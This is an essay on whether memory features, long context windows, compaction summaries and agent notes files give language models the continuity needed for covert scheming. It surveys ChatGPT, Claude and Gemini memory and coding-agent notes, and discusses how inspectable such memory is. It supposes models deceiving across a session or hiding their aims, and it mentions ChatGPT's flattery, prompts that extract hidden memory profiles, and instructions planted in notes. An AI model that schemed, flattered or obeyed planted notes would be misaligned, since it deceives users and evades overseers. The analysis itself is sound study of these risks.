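# Memory features, long contexts and agent notes: do they give AI systems the continuity of a human plotter?

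## Why a system that forgets would make a poor plotter

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. So do agents, in which a surrounding program lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. People who study the risks of these systems use the word "scheming" for the worry that a system with a misaligned aim, one its operator or user did not ask for and would not endorse, might behave well until it could pursue that aim openly.

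Much of the intuition that AI systems might plot comes from human cases, such as the officer or courtier who serves loyally for years and turns on his superiors once he has the means. One objection to the comparison is that such a man remembers all along what he is waiting for, whereas a language model on its own carries nothing from one conversation to the next. The objection is strongest for a model with no added memory. Since 2024 developers have supplied much of the missing memory in various ways, and people disagree about whether the objection still holds.

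### What a model keeps and what it loses

The lasting part of a model is its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Developers set them in training, which takes months and enormous quantities of writing, and the weights do not change in ordinary use. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load one static file and none of them alters it. Each running copy, processing its own text, is called an instance.

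Anything else that shapes a reply must be in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, pieces of words that average about three-quarters of a word each. The user's messages, the model's replies and any intermediate reasoning all count against the same limit, according to the developer documentation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book. Within that window, a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation or a house style from a handful of examples, but the essay adds that the model has no way to transfer what is in the context to its weights.

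A session is one continuous conversation or agent run that starts with an empty context. When it ends, the model loses whatever it learned during the session. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise states that text in the context does not automatically become long-term memory. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) still treats this gap between context and long-term memory as an unsolved research problem.

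This property is called statelessness. A stateless model's output depends only on its fixed weights, the text it receives now and some random sampling, and it keeps nothing from earlier calls. A chatbot can still refer back to what its user wrote two messages ago because the program around the model sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, instructs them to do this. It also mentions that the earlier replies in the transcript need not have come from Claude. A developer can write them, so even within a session the model's "memory" is a document that someone else controls.

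Both companies now offer to store that document on their own servers. This saves the developer some work but adds nothing to the model itself. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text as new input at every turn. Anthropic's version, a trial feature, deletes the stored conversation within an hour of its last use.

Suppose Anna uses a chatbot with any memory features switched off. On Monday she tells it that she is planning a surprise party for her brother Tom on 14 June and asks it to keep the secret. It agrees. Ten minutes later she asks which date she gave, and it answers correctly because her earlier messages are sent to the model again along with the question. On Tuesday Tom opens a new conversation with the same model and asks whether anyone has plans for him on the 14th. The model has the same weights as on Monday, but its only input is Tom's question, so it can't reveal the party.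 If Anna opened a new conversation to ask how many guests she had settled on, she would have to explain the party from scratch. In these new conversations the model has no record of its promise to keep the secret, and it would also have lost any plan to betray her at the right moment.

Willison reports hearing from users who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the mistaken hope of training a better bot. A year later, Willison (2025) amended his account because OpenAI had begun to feed details of past conversations into new ones for its paying users. Those details are stored outside the weights, however, and the model itself is still stateless.

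### What memory does for a plotter

A human conspirator relies on memory to do at least five things: hold on to the intention, track progress, keep the cover story consistent, know whom to trust, and learn from failed attempts. The Gunpowder Plot is an example of all five.

In May 1604 Robert Catesby and four other English Catholics swore each other to secrecy in London. They meant to kill King James I by blowing up the House of Lords at the opening of Parliament. The government kept postponing the opening, finally to 5 November 1605, so the plotters had to hold to their intention for some eighteen months. Meanwhile they rented a storeroom under the chamber and put 36 barrels of gunpowder in it, and somebody had to keep track of how much was in place and how much was still to come. Guy Fawkes looked after the storeroom, posing as a servant named "John Johnson", and kept to that name when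 searchers seized him. By late summer some of the powder had spoiled; the plotters noticed and brought in more. They also had to keep judging whether they could trust one another. When an anonymous letter warned Lord Monteagle to stay away from Parliament, Catesby suspected Francis Tresham, the newest recruit and Monteagle's brother-in-law, and confronted him.

Suppose Fawkes had woken every morning of 1605 with no memory of anything after 1603. He would still have been a capable soldier who understood explosives and had a religious grievance. But he would have been in a strange city, called by a name he did not recognise, with no idea what the barrels were for. Nobody could have relied on him for anything that took longer than a day, unless someone explained the whole plot to him each morning.

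Some of the five uses matter in any long job, not only in crime, because a person has to remember the goal, know what is done and learn from mistakes. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagines an office worker who cannot form new memories. This worker could follow written instructions, but would never notice that two fields on a form tend to get swapped, and would lose track of which subtasks were finished on a large project. Herd is interested in employability, and he expects companies to add memory because agents without it are frustrating to supervise. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to supply most of what a model lacks as a plotter, since it needs the same abilities to be a good employee.

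### The argument from statelessness

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A covert plot that lasts for weeks or months needs something that persists over that time: the intention at the very least, and in practice a record of progress, lies and allies as well.
2. A stateless model carries nothing from one session to the next.
3. So a stateless model cannot conduct a plot that outlasts a session.
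4. The person who behaves well until he gains power, and then turns, conducts just such a plot. He carries a hidden aim through all the years of good behaviour.
5. So people of that kind are poor evidence about what a stateless model would do if it gained power.

Several writers have made only part of this argument. *Not a Mastermind*, a popular explainer by wendywee, comes closest, claiming that the design of language models leaves them nowhere to preserve their schemes. It spends one sentence on this, then argues mainly that the models play roles their prompts suggest and that they imitate planning without doing it. For the claim about planning, it relies on a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, failed at familiar planning puzzles after researchers scrambled the names of the objects and actions, which is weak evidence about today's models.

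*No, LLMs are not scheming* (2024) responds to safety tests of OpenAI's o1 model and to a commentator who wrote that o1 would "double down on deception" more consistently than other models. The essay replies that if starting a new chat solves a problem, it isn't really a problem. This is a short version of the argument from statelessness. But the essay mainly argues that "scheming" is a category error because there is no entity behind the answers that could scheme. Someone who believes that will still believe it however much memory the system gains.

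TechSpot quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissing talk of a threat to humanity. He lists persistent memory as one of four things that language models lack, along with reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, to argue that such models will not reach human-level ability. None of these writers argues that forgetting makes human turncoats a misleading guide, so the five-step argument is best treated as unattributed.

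This is a decent argument, but it doesn't rule out deception within a single session, which can include a book's length of text or a long stretch of agent work. A model could tell a lie in its third message and keep it up through the three-hundredth, using the full transcript to stay consistent.

The step about people who turn is also somewhat imprecise, because "behaved well until he gained power" describes both a man who hid his ambition all along and a man who developed it only after taking office. Only the first had a plot to remember. If a model simply responded differently whenever the text in front of it indicated that it now had power, it would resemble the second man, and forgetting would not prevent the change in its behavior.

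A stateless model carries "nothing" from session to session only in the sense that it carries nothing new. Its weights stay the same, and so do any tendencies it acquired in training, just as the imaginary Fawkes still had his grievance after he forgot the plan. A large part of the disagreement is about how much a fixed set of tendencies could do without a remembered plan.

### How far the amnesia comparison goes

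Writers on both sides compare such systems to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories after an injury or illness but keep older ones. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison ("H.M." in the literature), developed the condition after brain surgery in 1953. *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) likens his condition to a network whose weights can no longer change, so that it can still recall what it learned earlier but cannot learn anything new. In *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead uses the film *Memento*, whose hero, Leonard, has the same condition and relies on notes, Polaroid photographs and tattoos.

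The model resembles the patient in the way that matters most here. Both have a lot of old knowledge, can hold a sensible conversation, and start each day from the same point.

The comparison with Molaison is misleading in other respects. His memory loss was less complete than a model's. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he became good at it over three days, though each time he had no memory of having tried before. Practice was still changing something in his brain, whereas a model's frozen weights do not change at all. Within a session, though, a model is far better off than Molaison, who lost track of what he was doing once something distracted him, because it can draw on thousands of words of exact transcript. A model also runs as many instances at once, all with the same weights, so it is hard even to define who has forgotten what.

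Leonard's case matters more, because he pursues a plot despite his amnesia. In *Memento*, he hunts the man he blames for his wife's death, and because he cannot remember the hunt, he relies entirely on what he has written down. Anyone who cites amnesia to show that a forgetful system could not pursue a long aim has to account for him. An agent that writes a notes file in one session and reads it in the next uses it roughly as Leonard uses his photographs.

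Leonard's photographs also have a weakness that an ordinary conspirator's memory does not. Another character who got hold of them could find out what he was after, and could send him after the wrong man with a false caption. Memory is *inspectable* if someone other than the system that uses it can read and understand it, and *editable* if someone can change or remove it with a predictable effect on later behaviour. By default, developers using OpenAI's interface receive a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which they can store and send back but cannot read, so it is not inspectable for them. A person who destroyed one of Leonard's photographs would not have edited his memory in this sense if a tattoo with the same message still led him to act as before. Human memory is hard to inspect or edit. King James's interrogators needed torture and several days to get the names of the other plotters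 out of Fawkes, and they had no means of altering what he believed.

Now that developers have given models memory, there are three main answers to the argument from statelessness. One is that the argument's central premise no longer holds, so the reason for setting the human examples aside is gone. Herd argues along these lines that a system with memory will accumulate beliefs and habits, possibly including skill at hiding what it does, and that its effective aims may shift as a result.

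Another answer is that memory has returned, but in a form that may make plotting harder. If what passes between sessions is text in a file, people can read it and delete parts of it. A plotter who had to write everything down where his employer could see it would be in a worse position than Catesby was.

The remaining answer is that memory was never the deciding factor. Some who hold this view are more worried than the original argument suggests they should be, because the weights that all instances share might carry a plan without any notes. Others are less worried. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that a drive for self-preservation comes from an evolutionary history that AI systems lack, and that they can accumulate knowledge and skill over time without a continuing self that wants things. He allows that models trained on human writing learn human patterns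 of seeking power and can act on them when the context brings them out. But on his account, those patterns depend on training and circumstance, and a long memory would not by itself give a system a reason to plot.

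## How chat products remember their users

The most familiar kind of AI memory is text about the user that a chatbot company stores and adds to the input of later conversations. Products differ considerably in who decides what to store and how much of it the user can see.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of its users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user could ask the chatbot to remember something, or the chatbot could pick up details by itself. OpenAI's examples include a user who owns a neighbourhood coffee shop and another whose toddler loves jellyfish. ChatGPT stored these details in a list of "saved memories", which users could view and delete in the settings. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the feature was available to free, paying and business users, and that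 they would now see a "Memory updated" notice when the list changed.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of the list's successor, describes the list's weaknesses. ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Entries also went out of date. The reliance on strong cues is slightly at odds with the earlier promise that the chatbot would pick up details by itself, and users' experience probably varied. Raphael Roche, a commenter under Herd's essay on memory and alignment, reported in 2025 that the user could edit the file but that the AI did most of the editing. His comment is one person's impression and doesn't say how many entries appeared without a request.

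A larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the list. OpenAI now calls the method behind this "dreaming". A background process goes through the chat history and writes up what seems worth knowing, even if the user didn't ask it to. Only paying users had the feature at first. On 3 June 2025, free users got a lighter version that looked at recent conversations and, according to OpenAI, provided short-term continuity.

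The current system dates from 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott (2026). Until then, dreaming had supplemented the list, because OpenAI did not think it good enough to work alone. Now the whole feature is built on dreaming, and the user sees a written summary instead of separate entries. OpenAI also reports that it cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which let it plan to give them the same kind of memory. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) gives the company's internal test scores. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. Even in OpenAI's own tests, then, the system got about a quarter of the time-sensitive questions wrong.

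According to OpenAI's late-2026 help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now draws on past chats and, depending on the plan and region, the user's stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail.

### How a remark gets into a later prompt

The original mechanism was simple. Willison documented it the day after the launch by getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation. He reports that the prompt described a tool called "bio". A tool is an action that a model can request by writing a specially addressed message, which the surrounding program then carries out. According to the prompt, the model could write whatever it wanted to remember to this tool, and the information would appear in its context in future conversations.

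The model decided what to write, within OpenAI's instructions, and the program saved the note and pasted it into the next conversation. Typing "remember this" only made the model more likely to call the memory tool. OpenAI did set some limits. For instance, it was training the chatbot not to record health details unless the user explicitly asked.

With dreaming, the system writes most of its memories outside the conversation, when the user is not present. A separate process reads many chats together and produces what OpenAI calls a memory state. This process can pick up things the user mentioned in passing and revise what it wrote before.

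The program then has to choose which stored information to give the model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer. Whatever it selects goes into the context window as text, along with the system prompt and the user's message.

OpenAI has published little about how those lines look. The best descriptions come from users who persuaded the chatbot to print them.

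### What Willison found in his profile

In spring 2025 Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT answered that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, then describes a prompt, already circulating among users, that asked for all the text under four named headings, complete and verbatim. The reply was a long profile:

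- "Assistant Response Preferences" recorded that he sometimes asks for theatrical personas, such as a walrus with a Russian accent, but still expects practical content underneath.
- "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" covered his programming interests and his calculations of the energy that AI uses.
- "Helpful User Insights" placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and called him an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans.
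- "User Interaction Metadata" gave the age of his account (237 weeks), his average message length, the share of his chats that had used each model, and a rating of his recent messages, 25% of which counted as "good interaction quality" and 7% as "bad".

A chatbot asked to recite its instructions can invent text, so a printout like this is not proof. But a model could hardly have guessed the age of Willison's account or the device he was using. One line lists him as active on two days in the last one day, which looks like a counting error in ordinary software. Willison also cites a separate investigation by Johann Rehberger, which pointed to a detailed summary that the program updates often and inserts at the start of each new chat.

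The loss of control troubled Willison more than the content did. He could read the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but this summary affected his results without his seeing it. He had to restart a test of how well a model could work out where a photograph was taken when he realised that it already had information about where he lived. He conceded that the summary was well edited and that his sillier conversations did not dominate it.

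Memory can also affect a chatbot's tone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In its review, which Willison quotes, the company said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Summary, search or retraining

When the April 2025 upgrade appeared, some observers wondered whether OpenAI had begun to adjust the model's weights for each user, which would have ended statelessness in the strict sense. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raised the possibility in a comment under Herd's essay and rejected it some weeks later.

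Gwern's main reason was the pattern of what ChatGPT recalled. Users found that it either recalled a detail from another session or did not, and that it drew on only a few other sessions at a time. Retrieval, which searches stored text for relevant items, would produce this pattern because a search either finds the relevant snippet or misses it. If OpenAI had retrained the model on a user's chats, he would have expected fuzzy recall, with traces of all the recent sessions appearing in the answers. He concluded that the feature combined retrieval with a written summary of the user.

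Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, gave an engineering reason. A company with many servers wants to send each request to whichever machine is free. If every user had their own adjusted model, each request would have to go to the machine holding that user's model, and many of the other machines would sit idle.

Gwern and Willison disagree on whether the system relied mainly on retrieval. Gwern thought it did, and Willison guessed the same at first but changed his mind after reading Rehberger. Both were inferring from the outside, and OpenAI has since rebuilt the system. The help page describes looking for relevant context, which suggests that the current system does some searching. The difference matters little for continuity, because on either account what passes from one chat to the next is text.

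The import features of rival products support this. In March 2026 Willison noticed that Anthropic's tool for bringing memories to Claude from another chatbot was just a prompt. The user pastes it into the old chatbot, which lists everything it has stored, and then pastes the list into Claude. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the same option for Gemini. Users couldn't move their memories between companies by copying and pasting if those memories were stored in specially adjusted weights.

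### Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's products

Anthropic, by contrast, started in August 2025 by letting Claude search a user's past chats only when the user asked, as Engadget reported in *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to*. Otherwise, each conversation began without any memory of earlier ones. Willison found that Claude had two tools for this, one to search old conversations and one to fetch the most recent. Each use appeared in the chat, so the user could tell when Claude was looking something up.

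A month later, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced a summary that was closer to ChatGPT's and that users could read and edit. Business customers got it first. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, individual subscribers got it in October 2025 and free users on 2 March 2026. A process rewrote the summary once a day until 10 July 2026, when Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation.

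Within about five weeks, ChatGPT went from a list of separate items to a continuously revised summary, and Claude went from a summary to separate items. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from 25 August 2026, describes the items as short files arranged by topic. By default, Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects, though a user can choose to include them. It does not store immigration status or criminal history even on request. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, now uses the same memory when it runs on the company's servers.

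Google at first let Gemini users type in facts for it to keep, and let subscribers ask it to look at past chats. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini would learn details and preferences from past conversations, with the setting on by default. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that by June 2026 this extended to Gemini Live, the spoken version.

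In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini consult a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data if the user connects them. According to Venkatachary's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026), Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for material relevant to the request and condenses it to fit the context window, a step Google calls "context packing". Much of this "memory" consists of records the user already had, which Gemini looks up when needed.

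Microsoft's Copilot also has long-term memory, according to Fortune (2026). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing search engine, recalled that his team had first meant to let users see and edit the profiles that an earlier Microsoft chatbot kept on them. The team hid the profiles because people took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

### One fact, a month later

Suppose Anna, who planned the surprise party, now has memory switched on. On 2 March she asks ChatGPT to help her word a resignation letter, and mentions that she is leaving a bank to teach maths from 1 April. She doesn't ask it to remember this.

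Under the 2024 design, her job change carried over to other conversations only if the model called its "bio" tool at that moment. The tool then added an entry such as "User is changing jobs and will start teaching maths in April" to her list, and she saw a notice. Under the present design, the chat goes into her history in any case, and the background process may later add the new job to its summary.

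On 2 April she opens a new chat and asks for help planning her week. The program combines her question with the stored text, so the model receives effectively one document in which a user who has just begun teaching maths wants to plan her week. The model suggests setting aside two evenings for lesson preparation. It would have given much the same advice if someone had typed the stored text into the prompt by hand.

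The stored sentence must also be updated as Anna's situation changes. An old-style entry would still have described her as changing jobs in June, even after she had done so. In OpenAI's example, dreaming changes the note "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over. Anna's note should change in the same way, but the company's own scores suggest that such revisions sometimes fail. She might then get advice about working out her notice at a bank she had already left.

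Claude could have the fact sooner, because it writes its topic files during the conversation. Gemini might get it from an email with the school's contract attached. Venkatachary admits that Gemini often treats a record of a transaction as a completed action, and so may recommend the sequel to a book the user has returned. If Anna had accepted the post and then withdrawn, Gemini could make the same mistake about her career. He also lists cases where the model misses a divorce, or suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said she doesn't usually eat steak.

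### What users can see and change

The makers' help pages give the following picture for the second half of 2026. Details vary with the plan and the country.

| Product | What it stores or draws on | What the user can see | What the user can change or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | A summary that it keeps revising, or the older list of saved memories; past chats, files and connected apps | A high-level summary, plus some of the sources behind an answer | Correct or delete items; ask it not to mention a subject; turn memory off; use a temporary chat |
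| Anthropic's Claude | Short files by topic; past chats, which paying users can have it search | Every topic file, and each search as it happens | Edit or delete any file; pause or erase all memory; use an incognito chat |
| Google's Gemini | Details from past chats; facts the user has saved; connected apps, if the user allows them | A memory summary; Gemini also tries to name the material it used | Correct it in conversation; delete chats; disconnect apps; turn off the use of past chats; use a temporary chat |

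The products differ most in the middle column. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* promises that users can see exactly what Claude remembers about them. OpenAI does not promise this. Its summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for display, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. The June 2026 summary restored some of the oversight that Willison had missed, though less than the old list provided.

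The memory controls also do less than a user might expect. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes a subject come up less often but leaves the original source in place. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. To remove a fact from ChatGPT or Gemini, a user may have to delete it in several places, since the product may otherwise pick it up again from an old chat or a connected app.

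### Whose memory it is

Nearly everything in Willison's profile was about Willison, and even the section on how the assistant should respond consisted of his tastes. When Shlok Khemani, a developer who studies these systems, analyzed ChatGPT's memory in September 2025, he found that its record of recent conversations included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Willison welcomed this because a chatbot that had gone wrong in one session would not carry its errors into the next. The record also excluded anything the model might have written in its replies for its own later use.

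This depends on the design, and other designs allow more. The "bio" instructions let the model save anything to memory. Claude's search covers old conversations, and the memory it shares with Cowork includes the state of the user's projects. Text from outside can also enter memory. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, writing on the security of AI agents, warn that if an attacker plants an instruction in a conversation, a summary of that conversation will include it.

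The separation between accounts is a firmer limit. ChatGPT uses what it has stored about Anna in her chats but not in her brother's, which draw on a separate store. Users can also have ChatGPT or Claude keep a project's memory apart from everything else. Information from one account could still influence a later model that serves everyone, because OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user objects, and Google trains on prompts, responses and the summaries used in answering them. But that information would be mixed with an enormous amount of other material during training.

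A store like this could help with two of the things Catesby and his friends needed memory for, keeping a story consistent and judging how far to trust someone, but only with one user at a time. A plot involving several users would need some other channel, because the instance talking to Tom can't read what another instance wrote about Anna. Anna can also move her memories to a rival product that runs a different model.

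## How long contexts, summaries and notes keep an agent's task going

Memory in chat products consists mostly of facts about the user. An agent that spends days on one job needs a record of the job's purpose, what it has finished and what went wrong. Developers first tried to fit that record into the context window by making the window longer. When the record outgrows the window, the program around the model uses summaries, notes files and searches of stored text.

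### How much fits in a window

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its standard context window held about 8,000 tokens. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists the windows of commonly used models, the longest of which held 200,000 tokens as of January 2024. The next month, Google gave a limited group of developers a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of a million tokens.

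Other companies took longer to reach a million tokens. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI offered developers a million-token window with GPT-4.1, went back to 256,000 tokens with GPT-5.2 and restored the million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. CodingFleet, a software vendor, then listed the same figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, gives test scores for inputs of up to a million tokens, so Astra's window must be at least about that long. The headline figure has stayed near a million since 2024, partly because longer windows take much more computation. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A window 125 times as long as GPT-4's first one needs about 15,600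 times as many.

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 83 hours to read aloud at 150 words a minute. Spread over the eighteen months of the Gunpowder Plot, that is about nine minutes of talk a day. An agent fills that space much faster than a conspirator's talk would, because the context holds every file it opens and every page of program output it receives, along with its own words.

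### Why a model can miss what its window holds

To produce each new token, a model uses a process called attention, which scores the earlier tokens for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. So a relevant passage tends to get less weight as the surrounding text grows.

In a simplified case, one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score zero. The standard formula gives the relevant token a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), where n is the number of other tokens. Its share of the weight falls from 96% among a thousand others to 2% among a million. Real models have many layers of attention, and training can teach them to score relevant text much higher, so this dilution isn't inevitable. But passages that resemble the right one also get high scores, and a longer context usually contains more of them.

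Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models, mostly from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a run of repeated words. Those models are now old, and Chroma benefits if people distrust long contexts because it sells software for searching stored text.

OpenAI's MRCR v2 is a harder test with more recent results. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the fifth. The table lists models roughly in order of release. Its last row comes from AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*, a leaderboard that collects published scores.

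| Model | Length of input in tokens | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
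| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 512,000 to 1 million | 98.1% | AnotherWrapper |

On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and Astra 100%. Willison thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long contexts. That seems fair for this kind of task, though progress has been uneven, and Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor. OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models at their highest reasoning setting. The test measures whether a model can find a passage when asked, but an agent on a long job often has to notice without a prompt that something from two days ago matters now.

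### When the window fills

A job that goes on long enough will outgrow even a million tokens. The program around the model, called the agent scaffold, then has to take something out. In outline, a typical scaffold works like this:

```
notes   = load the notes file
context = instructions + notes + task

repeat until the task is done:
    action  = the model's reply to the context
    result  = what happens when the scaffold runs the action
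    context = context + action + result

    if the action contains a note to keep:
        add the note to the notes file

    if the context is nearly full:
        summary = the model's summary of the context
        notes   = load the notes file again
        context = instructions + notes + task + summary
```

The model is still stateless, and the scaffold carries the record from one step to the next. If someone stops the program and restarts it a week later, its first line loads whatever the notes file contains, and the work can continue from there.

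Replacing the long context with a summary is called compaction. Suppose an agent has spent three days moving an online shop to a new payment provider, and its context has reached a million tokens. The scaffold asks the model for a summary and gets 5,000 tokens, which is 0.5% of the original length. Part of it might read:

> Goal: move all payments to the new provider without touching the refund code. Card payments work. Gift cards fail 3 of 12 tests because of a rounding error. Next step: fix the rounding.

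The summary keeps the goal, the one restriction, the state of the work and the next step. It drops the contents of the files the agent read, the full text of the error messages, and two failed attempts to fix the rounding on the first day. The agent can reopen the files, so losing their contents matters little. Losing the failed attempts is worse, because nothing in the new context would stop the agent from repeating them.

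OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction in Codex, its coding agent, could leave out details of why a fix had failed or how a component behaved. These losses build up because the model writes each new summary partly from the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Some systems lose details within a few steps. *AMBER* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their whole memory at each step. When the environment rejected an action as invalid, the reason went into memory. It was still there after two steps in 25.6% of runs and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents went on to repeat the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add to their memory. Keeping the error message therefore reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

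Another approach keeps the full record outside the context and lets the model consult it. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental version of Codex that keeps notes from one context window to the next and can also search the earlier windows. The agent can then look up a requirement or test result that it left out of its notes.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two approaches to memory in agents that play unfamiliar puzzle games. The first agent kept its memory in prose and cut 2,416 entries to 106 over many rounds of consolidation. Later agents had a complete log of every move and wrote small programs to work out from it what the board looked like, but the model learned from the log only what those programs extracted.

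### Notes files in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

An agent usually uses a compaction summary to continue the same task. A notes file stays on disk after the session ends and is available to any later session. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the best-known coding agents, each use one file of instructions from the user and a separate set of notes written by the agent.

In Claude Code the user's file is called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends using it for whatever the user would otherwise have to explain again, such as how to build the program or which coding style to follow. A company can set rules for all its staff in one such file, and a programmer can add rules for a single project in another. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows long ones less consistently. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick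 one arbitrarily. The file is only text in the context, so a company that wants to make an action impossible has to block it in the program's settings.

Claude Code also has "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself while it works. Claude saves only what seems useful for a future session, so some sessions add no notes. Each project has its own notes folder.

Codex reads a user's instructions from AGENTS.md files, loading the user's general file first and then the project's. In an example from OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, a payments team uses its file to tell the agent never to replace access keys without notifying the security channel.

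Codex's self-written notes are a more recent addition. OpenAI's *Memories* described them in spring 2026 as off by default. Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while, then works in the background to extract what seems useful and remove passwords and other secrets. Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026) lists the resulting files, which include a short summary that goes into later prompts, a longer searchable register, summaries of individual sessions, and reusable procedures and scripts called "skills". When Codex updates the collection, it drops material that no longer ranks among the most useful.

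OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers as a general assistant. Its SOUL.md file sets out the agent's character and ground rules. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) groups SOUL.md with CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md as files that load at the start of a session and that the agent itself can update. The division between the user's file and the agent's notes is therefore less strict than the product guides suggest. Claude Code, for example, can draft the first CLAUDE.md after examining a project.

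| Notes | Who writes them | When they enter the context | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md (Claude Code) | Mainly the user or the user's company | At the start of every session, in full | Instructions, coding standards, project layout |
| Auto memory (Claude Code) | Claude | At the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes | Build commands, lessons from debugging, the user's preferences |
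| AGENTS.md (Codex) | Mainly the user | At the start of a session | Working rules for a project or team |
| Memories (Codex) | Codex, in the background | A short summary in later prompts, with more detail available by search | Preferences, recurring tasks, known pitfalls |
| SOUL.md (OpenClaw) | The user and the agent | At the start of a session | Character and ground rules |

These files can also refer to others, for example a document on past design decisions. Gadgil and colleagues point out that such a document enters the context only if the agent decides to open it. That makes it less dependable as memory than a file that loads automatically. The agents tend to treat text in either kind of file as the user's own instructions, which is why planted notes are a security problem.

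### Searching a store too large to load

An agent with thousands of notes can't put them all in its context, so it has to rely on retrieval. In the usual method, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The program then measures how closely the embedding of the question, q, matches that of each note, d, with the cosine of the angle between them:

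cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only direction counts. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no similarity.

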